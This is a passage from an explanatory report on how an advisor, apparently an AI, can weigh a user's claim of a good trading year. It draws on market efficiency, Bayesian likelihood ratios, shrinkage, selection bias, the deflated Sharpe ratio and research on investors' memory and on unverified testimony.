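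FinMem's developers reported that their agent gained 62% on Tesla shares over six months in which the shares lost 20%. When Li and colleagues ran the agent over the same months, it gained 20% with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. They then built a longer test, FINSABER, covering 2004 to 2024. Its shares are chosen by fixed rules from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later failed or left the exchange, so that researchers can't test a strategy only on shares already known to have done well.

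When shares were chosen at random, buying and holding them returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. When the rule picked shares that had recently risen, FinAgent returned 14% a year and buying and holding returned 10%, but FinAgent did much worse than buying and holding relative to the risk it took. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha in any setting where Li and colleagues measured it. The models may have seen some of the historical data in training, which should have helped them.

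Li and colleagues conclude that these results fit market efficiency. But the results are better evidence against the original claims than for the theory, since two bad strategies can lose money in any market. One result even counts against the theory. ARIMA, a simple statistical forecasting method, beat buying and holding on both raw and risk-adjusted returns under two of the four rules for choosing shares. However, with more than a dozen strategies in the comparison, a few should win by chance. The agents also ran on models from 2024, so the test doesn't show what much stronger current models can do.

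### What makes a theory strong

Market efficiency is a fairly strong theory, but advisors also rely on much stronger and much weaker ones. A user who has built a motor that seems to produce more energy than it consumes is contradicting the conservation of energy, while one who feels better on a diet that official guidelines discourage is contradicting a nutritional guideline at most. The advisor can judge how far to trust each theory by how precisely people have tested it, over what range of cases, and how hard they have tried to find exceptions.

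Conservation of energy does extremely well on all of these. Physicists have tested it very precisely in everything from chemical reactions to particle collisions, and a working exception would make its discoverer rich and famous. Around 1930, energy seemed to disappear in a form of radioactive decay, and Niels Bohr considered whether the law might fail there. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unknown particle was carrying the energy away, and experimenters detected that particle, the neutrino, in 1956. Given this record, a hidden power source or a faulty meter is a far better explanation of the user's motor than new physics.

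Market efficiency has a more mixed record. Researchers have tested it in many markets, but the joint-hypothesis problem limits the precision of those tests. Each test also assumes a model of fair returns, so a defender can always blame that model when the test fails. The theory also fits some markets better than others. Fama reported in a 1991 review that one week's return helps predict the next much more for portfolios of small companies than for portfolios of the largest ones, although part of the difference arises because small companies' shares trade less often.

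Traders have a strong incentive to find exceptions to the theory, and unlike in physics, exploiting an exception removes it, because the trades correct the mispricing. But someone who finds a lasting exception has good reason to keep it secret. Published research therefore probably understates how many exceptions there are, which is one reason not to dismiss the trader's claim entirely.

Nutritional guidelines are usually weaker than a law like conservation of energy, which holds for everyone. Long trials are expensive, people don't keep to their assigned diets, and much of the evidence depends on what they remember eating. Guidelines also change. The 2015 edition of the American dietary guidelines dropped a numerical limit on cholesterol that earlier editions had recommended. More importantly, a guideline describes what is best for most people, so it can be correct and still not suit a particular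 user.

### Putting doubt about the theory into the prior

An advisor therefore needs to know how rare exceptions are if the theory is right, and also how likely it is to be right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two. They were concerned with scientific reports that put the risk of a catastrophe at, say, one in a billion. Such a figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

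P(claim) = P(claim if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(claim if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's own estimate.

Ord and colleagues say that an argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in its calculations. Market efficiency is one of their examples of a theory. It might be wrong in general, or it might be right in general but fit the trader's part of the market badly. If the advisor is 95% confident that the theory is right in general, and 95% confident that it fits the trader's market if so, the chance that it applies is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

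Suppose also that someone like the trader has a 0.5% chance of an edge if the theory applies and a 15% chance if it does not. All these numbers are illustrative. The prior is then:

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 15% = 0.45% + 1.5% ≈ 2%

The 15% is well below even odds because mispriced shares don't help someone who can't identify them. Sharpe's arithmetic still applies too, so any winnings before costs have to come from other active investors.

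The second term accounts for about three quarters of the total, even though the advisor thinks the theory is only 10% likely to fail. The first term is at most 0.5%, even with full confidence in the theory, because an edge is so rare where the theory holds. Halving that 0.5% would lower the prior only from 1.95% to about 1.7%, whereas doubling the chance that the theory fails to 20% would raise the prior to 3.4%. The advisor should therefore spend more effort on whether the theory fits this trader's market than on exactly how rare an edge is in an efficient one.

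Doubt about the theory matters less when exceptions are common anyway. The next table applies the same formula to all three users, again with illustrative numbers.

| Claim | Theory applies | True if it applies | True if it does not | Prior | Part of the prior due to doubt about the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A motor produces more energy than it consumes | 99.9999% | 0% | 0.1% | one in a billion | all |
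| A trader has an edge | 90% | 0.5% | 15% | 2% | 77% |
| A person does better on a diet that guidelines discourage | 75% | 15% | 40% | 21% | 47% |

The trader's 2% falls within the 1–3% range suggested by the records of day traders. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because the two estimates are not independent. Those records also influence what seems a reasonable chance of an edge in an efficient market. The advisor should use one estimate or a compromise between them as the prior, rather than lowering it once for the base rate and again for the theory.

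By the same numbers, if the trader does have an edge, there is a 77% chance that it comes from a situation the theory doesn't fit, so the advisor should ask which shares the trader buys, how many professionals follow them, and what the trader knows that those professionals don't. Someone who trades the largest chipmakers on public news is in the kind of market where the theory works best. The advisor might put the chance that the theory applies there at 95% or more, which would lower the prior for an edge to about 1%. A trader who specializes in small suppliers that few analysts follow is more likely to be an exception, and a prior of 3% or 4% would be reasonable.

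## What a short personal record can show

The 2% prior does not include the user's good year. An 18-point lead has a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, because with a tracking error of 20%, leads of this size are common among traders with no edge.

### The likelihood ratio for one year

Assume that a trader's yearly lead over the index follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its centre is the trader's edge, *a*, and its standard deviation is the tracking error, *s*. The probability of a lead close to *x* is then proportional to exp(−(*x* − *a*)²/2*s*²), where exp(*y*) means e to the power *y*. For a trader without an edge, *a* is zero. Dividing the probability with an edge by the probability without one gives:

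likelihood ratio = exp((*ax* − *a*²/2) / *s*²)

The user's lead is 18 points and the tracking error is 20 points. If having an edge means beating the index by 10 points a year on average, the likelihood ratio is e^((180 − 50)/400), or about 1.4. This raises the probability of an edge from 2% to about 2.7%.

Counting traders gives the same result. Among 10,000 traders like the user, 200 have a 10-point edge and 9,800 have none. In any one year, about 7 of the 200 and 261 of the 9,800 will beat the index by 17 to 19 points. If one of these 268 traders talks to an advisor, that trader very probably has no edge.

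The 10-point edge is an arbitrary choice, so the next table repeats the calculation for other sizes, keeping the prior at 2%.

| Assumed edge (points a year) | Likelihood ratio from the user's year | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.21 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.38 | 2.7% |
| 18 | 1.50 | 3.0% |
| 40 | 0.82 | 1.6% |

The ratio peaks when the assumed edge equals the observed lead. It falls for larger edges because a trader with a 40-point edge would usually have done much better. Setting *a* equal to *x* in the formula gives a maximum of exp(*z*²/2), where *z* is the lead divided by the tracking error. Here *z* is 0.9, so the maximum is 1.5. Spreading the assumption over several possible edges can't raise this maximum, because the combined ratio is an average of the separate ones. So if the prior is 2%, no assumption about the size of the edge can bring the posterior above 3%.

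*Approximate Bayesian Model Selection with the Deviance Statistic* (2013) credits this bound to a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage. The bound is generous to the trader because it uses whichever edge turns out to fit the result best. It can never fall below 1, so it can't show that a year's results count against an edge. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* (2023) proposes a measure that can fall below 1. When the edge may be positive or negative, this measure equals the bound divided by about 2.33. For the trader that gives 0.64, which is weak evidence that there is no edge in either direction.

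Some users will have calculated a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if there were no edge. For a *z* of 0.9 it is 18%, which means that about 18% of unskilled traders would do at least this well. It does not mean that the user has an 82% chance of being skilled, because that chance also depends on how many traders are unskilled and how often skilled ones do this well. As *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (2026) points out, even a small p-value does not necessarily favour the alternative explanation.

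### Years needed to detect an edge

If the years are independent, the advisor can multiply their likelihood ratios. Ten years with the same average lead of 18 points would give a combined ratio of 1.38 to the tenth power, or about 26, and a posterior of about 34%. The p-value for such a record is about 0.2%, which most researchers would consider strong evidence, but the trader still probably wouldn't have a 10-point edge.

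Most traders with a 10-point edge would also take longer than this to show it, because they would lead by an average of 10 points a year, not 18. A year with a 10-point lead has a ratio of only 1.13, so it would take 31 such years to get from 2% to even odds.

Researchers often ask instead when a result becomes statistically significant. They divide the average lead by its standard error, which is the tracking error divided by the square root of the number of years, and look for a t-statistic of about 2. The expected t-statistic after *n* years is *a*√*n*/*s*, so the number of years required is:

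*n* = (2*s*/*a*)²

A trader with a true edge of 10 points needs 16 years of results for the expected t-statistic to reach 2. With an edge of 5 points it takes 64 years, and with 3 points it takes 178, longer than anyone's career. Even after 16 years, a trader with a 10-point edge has only an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, because half of such traders will have done worse than average. An 80% chance takes about 32 years.

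A short record is therefore also poor evidence against an edge. After one year, a trader with a 10-point edge has about a 7% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, so a test with that threshold would miss about 93% of such traders. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five common mistakes in judging investment skill, including ignoring this problem and reading a p-value as the probability that there is no skill. The Sharpe ratio is an investor's average return above cash divided by its standard deviation. The trader's 0.9 is the same calculation with the index in place of cash.

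Splitting the year into months doesn't add any evidence about the edge. Each monthly lead is smaller and noisier relative to the monthly edge, and multiplying twelve monthly ratios gives 1.38 again. What helps is a higher ratio of edge to noise, which some day traders can achieve by making many separate bets. The most successful trader in the Brazilian records had very uneven daily earnings, but someone with the same swings and a true average of US$310 a day would reach an expected t-statistic of 2 in about 273 trading days, a little over a year. (Picking the best of many records introduces a separate bias.)

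### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that returns are normally distributed, that the advisor knows the tracking error, and that the 18-point lead is correctly adjusted for risk. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the ratio can change a lot, and the first is probably the most dangerous.

Suppose a trader sells options that pay the buyer if the market crashes. They might beat the index by 18 points in five years out of six and trail it by 90 points in the sixth. Their average lead is zero, but in most years they look skilled. One good year is only 1.2 times as probable for a trader who could earn those 18 points every year without the crash risk as for this one. Ten good years in a row are about 6 times as probable, and about one in six traders with no edge would have such a run. The tracking error estimated from those ten years would be close to zero, so the normal formula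 would give an enormous ratio. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, calculate how long a record must be to support a claim about skill, and show how rare large losses increase the length required.

The tracking error of 20% is also an estimate. If it comes from twelve monthly results, the true figure could plausibly be from 14% to 34%. At 14%, the maximum ratio is 2.3 and the posterior could reach 4.5%, while at 34% the maximum ratio is 1.15. Volatile periods also tend to cluster, so an estimate from a calm year may be too low for later years. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this clustering affects the uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio.

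Risk adjustment can remove most of the evidence. In the earlier example, the capital asset pricing model left 14 points of the lead unexplained, which lowers the ratio for a 10-point edge from 1.38 to 1.25. If a good year for semiconductors explains another 10 points, the remaining lead is 4. A lead smaller than half the assumed edge has a ratio below 1, so the year would now count slightly against a 10-point edge. (Removing the sector's movements would lower the tracking error as well, which makes the remaining evidence sharper in whichever direction it points.)

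Multiplying ratios over many years also assumes that the edge lasts. Competitors may copy the method, and a trader with ten good years may have been skilled for the first four and lucky since.

### Shrinkage

The analysis so far has assumed that the trader has either a 10-point edge or none. A true edge can be any size, or negative, and someone deciding whether to trade full time needs to know how large theirs probably is. The observed lead of 18 points includes the year's luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling the individual's result toward the group average, and it pulls noisier results further.

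Suppose true edges among comparable traders follow a bell curve with a mean of −2 points a year, because of costs, and a standard deviation of 3 points. The advisor now has two sources of information about this trader. The group average has a variance of 3², since individual traders differ from it by that much. The trader's average lead over *n* years has a variance of 20²/*n*. Bayes' rule says to weight each source by one divided by its variance, which gives:

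estimated edge = *Z* × own average + (1 − *Z*) × group average

*Z* = *n*/(*n* + *k*)

Here *k* is the variance within individuals divided by the variance between them, 400/9, or about 44. For a single year *Z* is 1/45, or about 0.02. The estimated edge is 0.02 × 18 + 0.98 × (−2), or about −1.6 points a year, so even after beating the index by 18 points, the trader should expect to trail it slightly in future.

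The average of −2 and the spread of 3 are illustrative. The spread is more than twice what Fama and French estimated for professional funds before fees, to allow for more variation among private traders. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact spread, because one year like this would produce a positive estimate only if the standard deviation of true edges exceeded 6.7 points.

This model's results are fairly close to those of the earlier calculation. In the model, 2% of traders have an edge above 4.2 points a year, and the user's good year raises the probability that the user is one of them to 2.7%. About a quarter of traders in the model have a positive edge, usually a small one, which is probably optimistic given the Taiwanese and Brazilian records.

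Over longer periods the two models come apart. The table assumes that the trader keeps up an average lead of 18 points.

| Years | Posterior for a 10-point edge, against none | *Z* | Estimated edge after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.02 | −1.6 points |
| 5 | 9% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 34% | 0.18 | +1.7 points |
| 20 | 93% | 0.31 | +4.2 points |

After twenty years, one model puts the probability of a 10-point edge close to 1, while the other estimates an edge less than half that size. The second estimate is lower because that model assumes a bell curve, which makes a 10-point edge a one-in-30,000 event. If there are a few exceptional traders whom a bell curve leaves out, shrinkage will badly underestimate them. A twelve-month record can't distinguish between these models, but both lead to the same advice for a record that short.

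### Credibility in insurance

Insurers have used the same formula for decades. When a business renews its policy, its own claims are few and erratic, and the average for similar customers may not fit it, so the insurer combines the two to set the premium. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) attributes the general version of the formula to Bühlmann and Straub, who published it in 1970. Actuaries call *Z* the credibility of the customer's own record, and *k* is the amount of experience at which the record and the group average count equally. For the trader, *k* is 44 years.

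*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a textbook, gives the example of a customer whose claims averaged 1,000 a year over five years, in a group that averages 1,500. For this group *k* is 2.89, so *Z* is 5/7.89, or 0.63, and the estimate for the customer is 1,185. Five years of claims therefore get a weight of 63%, compared with 10% for five years of trading. The claims get more weight because yearly variation in each customer's claims obscures the differences between customers less than luck obscures the differences between traders' true edges.

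The formula gives the best estimate on a straight line between the record and the group, so it needs only these variances and averages, not a full probability distribution. That makes it easy to use but limits it when the real relationship is not a straight line, as with the exceptional traders above. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) also applied it to ten years of results from 96 American insurers of commercial vehicles and found the predictions miscalibrated. When a small account gets a low weight, the formula moves its estimate toward an average that counts large accounts more heavily, which may be the wrong average for a small account.

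The same objection applies to the trader's estimate. With a *Z* of 0.02, the group average gets about 98% of the weight, so changing that average from −2 to 0 moves the estimate by almost 2 points. Adding 10 points to the user's return would move it by only 0.2. An advisor who wants a better estimate for this user should therefore focus on the comparison group.

### Regression to the mean

Shrinkage implies that people with extreme results will on average have less extreme ones next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In the model above, traders who beat the index by 18 points this year will trail it by about 1.6 points on average next year, and those who trailed it by 18 will trail it by about 2.4. The gap between the groups shrinks from 36 points to less than one, although nobody's skill has changed. It shrinks because many traders in the first group were lucky and many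 in the second were unlucky, and their luck won't carry over.

The user has about a 47% chance of beating the index again next year. If they quit their job and then have an ordinary year, they may blame the pressure of trading for a living. If they take a course after a bad year and then improve, they may credit the course. Regression to the mean would produce both patterns even if neither the pressure nor the course had any effect.

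Regression doesn't mean that the trader is due for a bad year. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, illustrate this with a sample of 50 children from a city where the average IQ is 100. The first child tested has an IQ of 150. Many people still expect the whole sample to average 100, as if later children would have to make up for the first. The expected average is 101, because the other 49 should average 100, which dilutes the first score but doesn't cancel it. Likewise, the trader's 18-point lead doesn't make later years any worse. Over ten years they should expect an average lead of about 0.4 points, made up of one excellent year and nine slightly poor ones.

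### How people read small samples

Tversky and Kahneman's "Belief in the Law of Small Numbers" describes the belief that a small sample must closely resemble its population, as a very large sample does. They found this belief among psychologists, who should have known better. A questionnaire handed out at two professional meetings described an experiment on 20 subjects with a significant result (*z* = 2.23) and asked how likely it was that another 10 subjects would give a significant result when analyzed separately. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable estimate is 48%, and only 9 of 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

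The same people misread failures to replicate. In another question, a student finds a striking effect in 40 animals, repeats the experiment with 20 more and gets a weaker, non-significant result in the same direction. Thirty respondents recommended looking for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, which was the most popular answer. But the difference was well within what chance produces. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that someone who always finds a cause for such differences never sees how much samples vary by chance. A trader who leads by 18 points one year and trails by 5 the next could easily make the same mistake. The 23-point change is less than one standard deviation of the difference between two years, which is 28 points, so chance is enough to explain it.

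These results come from a short article that Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers?”*, calls "shockingly sparse" on its methods. To the best of his knowledge, nobody had replicated it when he recommended a plan by Hong and Feldman to test its claims on members of the public with samples of different sizes.

Griffin and Tversky offered a more general account in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much of it there is or how credible it is). A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who hardly knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. Griffin and Tversky propose that people focus mainly on strength and adjust too little for weight.

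A draft of the paper appears as Tversky (1990) in *Decision Under Conflict*. In the paper's central experiment, 16 students judged which way a spun coin was biased. They knew it landed on one side three times in five, but not which side. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. In all four samples below, heads lead by five, so the correct probability that the coin favours heads is 88%.

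| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

Students were slightly too confident after five heads in a row and far too cautious after 33 spins with a modest majority. Griffin and Tversky use this to explain why earlier experimenters disagreed. Edwards's participants updated too little after seeing many chips with a moderate majority, while the researchers in the 1971 study expected too much from moderately strong effects in small samples.

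Like the five heads, a one-year lead of 18 points is a striking result from very little data. A less striking record can be better evidence, though many people would probably be less impressed by it. With the same tracking error, someone who led the index by 6 points a year for 20 years would have a *z* of 1.3 and a maximum ratio of 2.5, compared with the user's ratio of 1.5.

The user's ratio of 1.4 is equivalent to a signal that is right 58% of the time. Augenblick and colleagues found in experiments that people overreact to signals in this range, but their fitted curve implies that people would treat a ratio of 1.4 as about 1.45, which is hardly an overreaction. The same curve, extended slightly beyond the strengths they tested, implies that people would treat the ten-year ratio of 26 as about 9. In a follow-up, Augenblick and colleagues also varied the prior and found that people modestly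 neglected the base rate and made the same errors about signal strength. They also found that people react too little to the number of signals and, when they have to pay for information, buy too many weak signals and too few strong ones.

Participants in the card experiments, however, could see exactly how many cards of each suit were in each deck. A trader who sees a gain of 30% has to work out the tracking error, and may not think of it at all. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* models situations like this, where a signal's strength depends on several features. In the model, people start from the strength they are used to and adjust only for the features they notice. A user who notices the size of the gain but not the noise behind it could overestimate the strength of the evidence by much more than the card experiments suggest.

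### When one observation is enough

A single observation can settle a question if it would be nearly impossible under one of two competing explanations. Until Dutch sailors saw black swans in Western Australia in 1697, European writers used them as an example of something that doesn't exist. If all swans are white, the probability of seeing a black one is zero, so one clear sighting refutes the claim however many white swans people have counted. In practice, the chance of a mistake limits the likelihood ratio. If observers wrongly report a black swan once in every thousand outings, one report can have a ratio of at most 1,000, which is still enough for most purposes.

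A single counterexample refutes only a claim that allows no exceptions. One black swan barely affects the claim that nearly all swans are white. A user who once bought something at a shop on a Sunday can refute the claim that it never opens on Sundays, but one quiet visit is little evidence about whether the shop is usually crowded. Market efficiency, as economists defend it, is like the claim about crowds. It implies that many traders without an edge will have excellent years, so an excellent year does not contradict it.

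The trader's record could have been nearly decisive with less noise. With a tracking error of 4% instead of 20%, an 18-point lead would be 4.5 standard deviations from zero. The likelihood ratio for a 10-point edge would be about 3,400, which would raise a prior of 2% to about 99% after one year. But the calculation relies heavily on returns following a bell curve that far from the centre, and a trader who sells insurance against crashes can show equally steady gains until a crash comes. The advisor would need to know how the user made the money before accepting the 99%.

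## What the user's report leaves out

The likelihood ratio of 1.4 applies only if the advisor has seen a complete record that was chosen before anyone knew how it would turn out. The advisor has only a message reporting a good year, which the trader chose to send. The trader might have sent it after one good year in their only account, after nine failed accounts and one good one, or after misremembering an average year.

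### Who asks

In the earlier example, 200 of the 10,000 traders have a 10-point edge. In a typical year, about 1,870 of the 10,000 beat the index by at least 18 points, and about 1,820 trail it by at least that much. The winners are much more likely to ask about trading full time, so an advisor that judged private traders by its own conversations would think that most of them do very well.

This imbalance doesn't by itself weaken the user's evidence. If everyone with a lead of about 18 points writes in, the advisor hears from 7 traders with an edge and 261 without, whether or not the losing traders write too. The odds change only if skilled and unskilled traders with the same record differ in how readily they ask:

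likelihood ratio of the message = likelihood ratio of the record × (chance that a skilled trader with this record asks ÷ chance that an unskilled one does)

If skilled traders were half as likely to ask, perhaps because many already manage money for a living, the ratio would fall from 1.38 to 0.69. An advisor has little basis for estimating this relative likelihood, and it may well be close to 1.

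A bigger problem is that the user may report only the best results from their own history. Bailey and López de Prado (2014) note in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* that researchers and investors tend to report only positive outcomes. "My share trading returned 30%" may describe the better of two accounts, or the one method that worked after several others failed. The user may leave out an account closed two years ago because it seems irrelevant, without meaning to hide anything.

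### The best of ten

A strategy with no edge has about an 82% chance of ending the year with a lead below 18 points, or a *z* below 0.9. If ten such strategies are independent, there is a 13% chance (0.816 to the tenth power) that all ten fall short, and so an 87% chance that at least one does as well as the user did. Choosing the best of several years has the same effect. Someone with no edge who has traded for three years has a 46% chance of having at least one year this good.

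*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how good the best of several worthless strategies should look. With ten strategies and one year of data, the best is expected to have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57. By the same reasoning, if the tracking error is 20%, the best of ten should lead an index by about 31 points, so a lead of 18 is rather poor.

It can even count against the user. Suppose a trader's 10-point edge would help all ten strategies equally. The likelihood ratio of the best result is then the ratio for a single result, multiplied nine times by the relative chance that another strategy did worse. About 66% of skilled results and 82% of unskilled ones fall below an 18-point lead, which gives:

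1.38 × (0.655 / 0.816)⁹ ≈ 0.19

The probability of an edge falls from 2% to about 0.4%, because a skilled trader's best strategy would usually have done better than the one reported. If instead only one of the ten strategies could have an edge, the likelihood ratio is 0.86, so the report is almost no evidence either way. Even if one of them does have an edge, there is an 84% chance that the reported strategy is one of the other nine.

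These figures apply only if the strategies are independent. Ten accounts that all hold semiconductor shares will rise and fall together, so they count as far fewer than ten independent trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the effective number statistically, from how much the trials overlap.

### Correcting for the number of trials

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced, raises the standard for a record as the number of trials grows. It compares the record with the best result that luck would be expected to produce:

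deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ((*SR* − *SR*₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *γ*₃*SR* + (*γ*₄ − 1)*SR*²/4))

*SR*₀ = √*V* × ((1 − *γ*)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ*Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*)))

*SR* is the Sharpe ratio per period, measured over *T* periods, and *SR*₀ is the highest Sharpe ratio expected from *N* unskilled trials whose Sharpe ratios have variance *V*. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and *γ* is a constant of about 0.577. *γ*₃ measures how lopsided the returns are, and *γ*₄ measures how common extreme returns are. These two terms adjust for returns that don't follow a bell curve, so a record with occasional crashes gets a lower score.

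For one year of normally distributed returns, the formula is roughly Φ(*z* − the expected best *z*). The table shows this calculation for the user's 18-point lead.

| Independent strategies tried | Chance that at least one leads by 18 points | Expected best lead | Deflated score of the user's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0 points | 82% |
| 4 | 56% | 21 points | 44% |
| 10 | 87% | 31 points | 25% |
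| 100 | almost 100% | 51 points | 5% |

Researchers usually look for a score of at least 95%. The score is one minus a p-value, not the probability that the trader is skilled. Harvey (2013) proposes a related correction, which reduces the reported Sharpe ratio itself by a "haircut" that depends on the number of tests.

Longer records help, but searching through enough configurations can still turn up a good result by chance. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, the best of only 45 worthless configurations is expected to show a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1. They add that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, so investors usually can't tell how much of a result comes from the search.

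Users who get their strategies from AI agents may not know how many were tested, because an agent can try dozens on past prices before showing one result. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every test an agent runs and uses the total to correct the result. Two language models searched for strategies in American shares and exchange-traded funds, with up to 100 candidates per search. None of the strategies they found passed the evaluation, though simple passive investments did. The rejected strategies may still have some value, since a moderate edge can take decades to confirm, as with the trader's.

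The correction also does not account for a faulty record, because counting trials only adjusts for luck. Gencay planted a strategy that cheated by using future prices, and it passed every statistical test with a Sharpe ratio of 35.

### What investors remember

The user's 30% may also be wrong. Glaser and Weber (2007), in *Why inexperienced investors do not learn*, asked 215 customers of an online broker to estimate their past returns and compared the answers with their actual results. The investors could hardly give a correct estimate. Experienced investors made smaller arithmetic errors, but experience did not seem to correct how they rated themselves against others.

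A user's report can be incomplete partly because of how brokers present results. Hackethal (2017), in *Ignorant Investors, Unimaginative Regulators*, notes that most account statements list gains and losses for each holding but don't show how the whole portfolio did. Suppose the user sold half of a $100,000 portfolio for a 30% gain and still holds the other half, which has fallen by 10%. They might sincerely say that their trading returned 30%, though the whole portfolio gained 10%, which is less than the index. Deposits cause a similar error, since an account that grows from $10,000 to $13,000 has earned nothing if the owner paid in $3,000.

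Investors also seem to judge themselves by the trades they have closed. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (*Disposed to Be Overconfident*, 2026) studied customers of a Dutch bank and participants in experiments, and found that people who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their ability. Many investors sell winners and hold on to losers, so their closed trades make their results look better than they are. The Dutch investors also remembered more gains than they had made, but remembered their losses about accurately. Bocconi University's summary of *Investor Memory*, by Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, describes a broader bias, in which people remember good investment outcomes too often and bad ones too seldom.

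The advisor can treat poor recall as extra noise. If users' estimates of their lead are typically off by 15 points in either direction, the standard deviation rises from 20 to 25 points, and the ratio for a 10-point edge falls from 1.38 to 1.23. If users also overstate their lead by 10 points on average, the ratio falls to 1.05, and the report is then almost no evidence. Both error sizes are illustrative.

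### Facts the user doesn't think to mention

Users can remember everything correctly and still omit what matters, because they don't know which facts an expert would need. The best evidence comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

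When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these people did, and named a relevant condition more often.

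Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned more symptoms later. The participants left out symptoms even though they could have copied them from the scenario in front of them. Patients at home have no written scenario to copy from, and may not have noticed every symptom.

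Incomplete accounts explain only part of the poor results. During the conversations, the models named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, about 26 points less than when they worked alone, and some of that drop came from models misreading what users wrote. The larger loss came afterwards, when users left the correct suggestion out of their answers. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a model can't account for a symptom or a closed trading account that the user doesn't mention.

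### The worth of an unverified report

Besides asking what the user's report leaves out, the advisor must allow for the chance that the report is false. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for doing so, based on a version of the poker-chip experiments.

There are two urns. A share *p* of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of the chips in the blue urn are blue. Someone draws a chip from one of the urns and reports its colour, and the report is right with probability *q*. A report of "red" can come about in two ways, because the chip may be red and the report true, or the chip may be blue and the report false. Adding the two for each urn gives:

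likelihood ratio of the report = (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)) / ((1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*))

If *p* is 0.8, seeing a red chip has a likelihood ratio of 4. Hearing about it from someone who is right 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8) has a ratio of 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. The report is as good as seeing the chip when *q* is 1, and it provides no evidence when *q* is one half, because the ratio is then 1. When *q* is below one half, a report of "red" is evidence for the blue urn.

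The same reasoning applies to the trader. About 34% of traders with a 10-point edge lead by at least 18 points in a year, compared with about 18% of traders without one, so a verified lead of at least 18 has a ratio of 1.87. This is higher than 1.38 because it includes much larger leads. If the user is right 80% of the time, an unverified claim of such a lead has a ratio of 1.31. The formula treats errors in both directions as equally likely, but a hopeful trader will rarely report a good year as a bad one. If every trader who had a good year reports it, and one in five of the rest also claims one, the ratio is 1.37, only slightly higher.

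The formula also limits the ratio to at most *q*/(1 − *q*), however decisive the reported fact is. For a reporter who is right 80% of the time, that limit is 4. Suppose every trader with an edge had a certain kind of record and no other trader did. A verified copy would settle the question, but an unverified claim to have one would raise the probability of an edge only from 2% to about 7.5%. A brokerage statement is therefore much more useful when the claimed record is strong than when it is weak.

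David Hume similarly argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event. In the example above, the claim makes an edge more likely than not only if the user is right more than 98% of the time, so that a false report is rarer than an edge. Hume's test is much easier to pass for the year's return, because nearly one trader in five leads by 18 points or more. The advisor can readily believe that the user did this once, but it needs far more evidence that the user can do it repeatedly.

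### Discounting a report and discarding it

Arnold and colleagues used the urns to test how language models treat such reports. A model learned what the two urns contained and how likely each was, saw one chip, and then heard another participant report the colour of a second chip. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model did not know this. It then stated how reliable it thought the participant was and gave its final estimate. The experimenters changed only the participant's description between sessions, using 22 versions that ranged from "another participant" to "a Black male professor". They ran 6,600 sessions in English on ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

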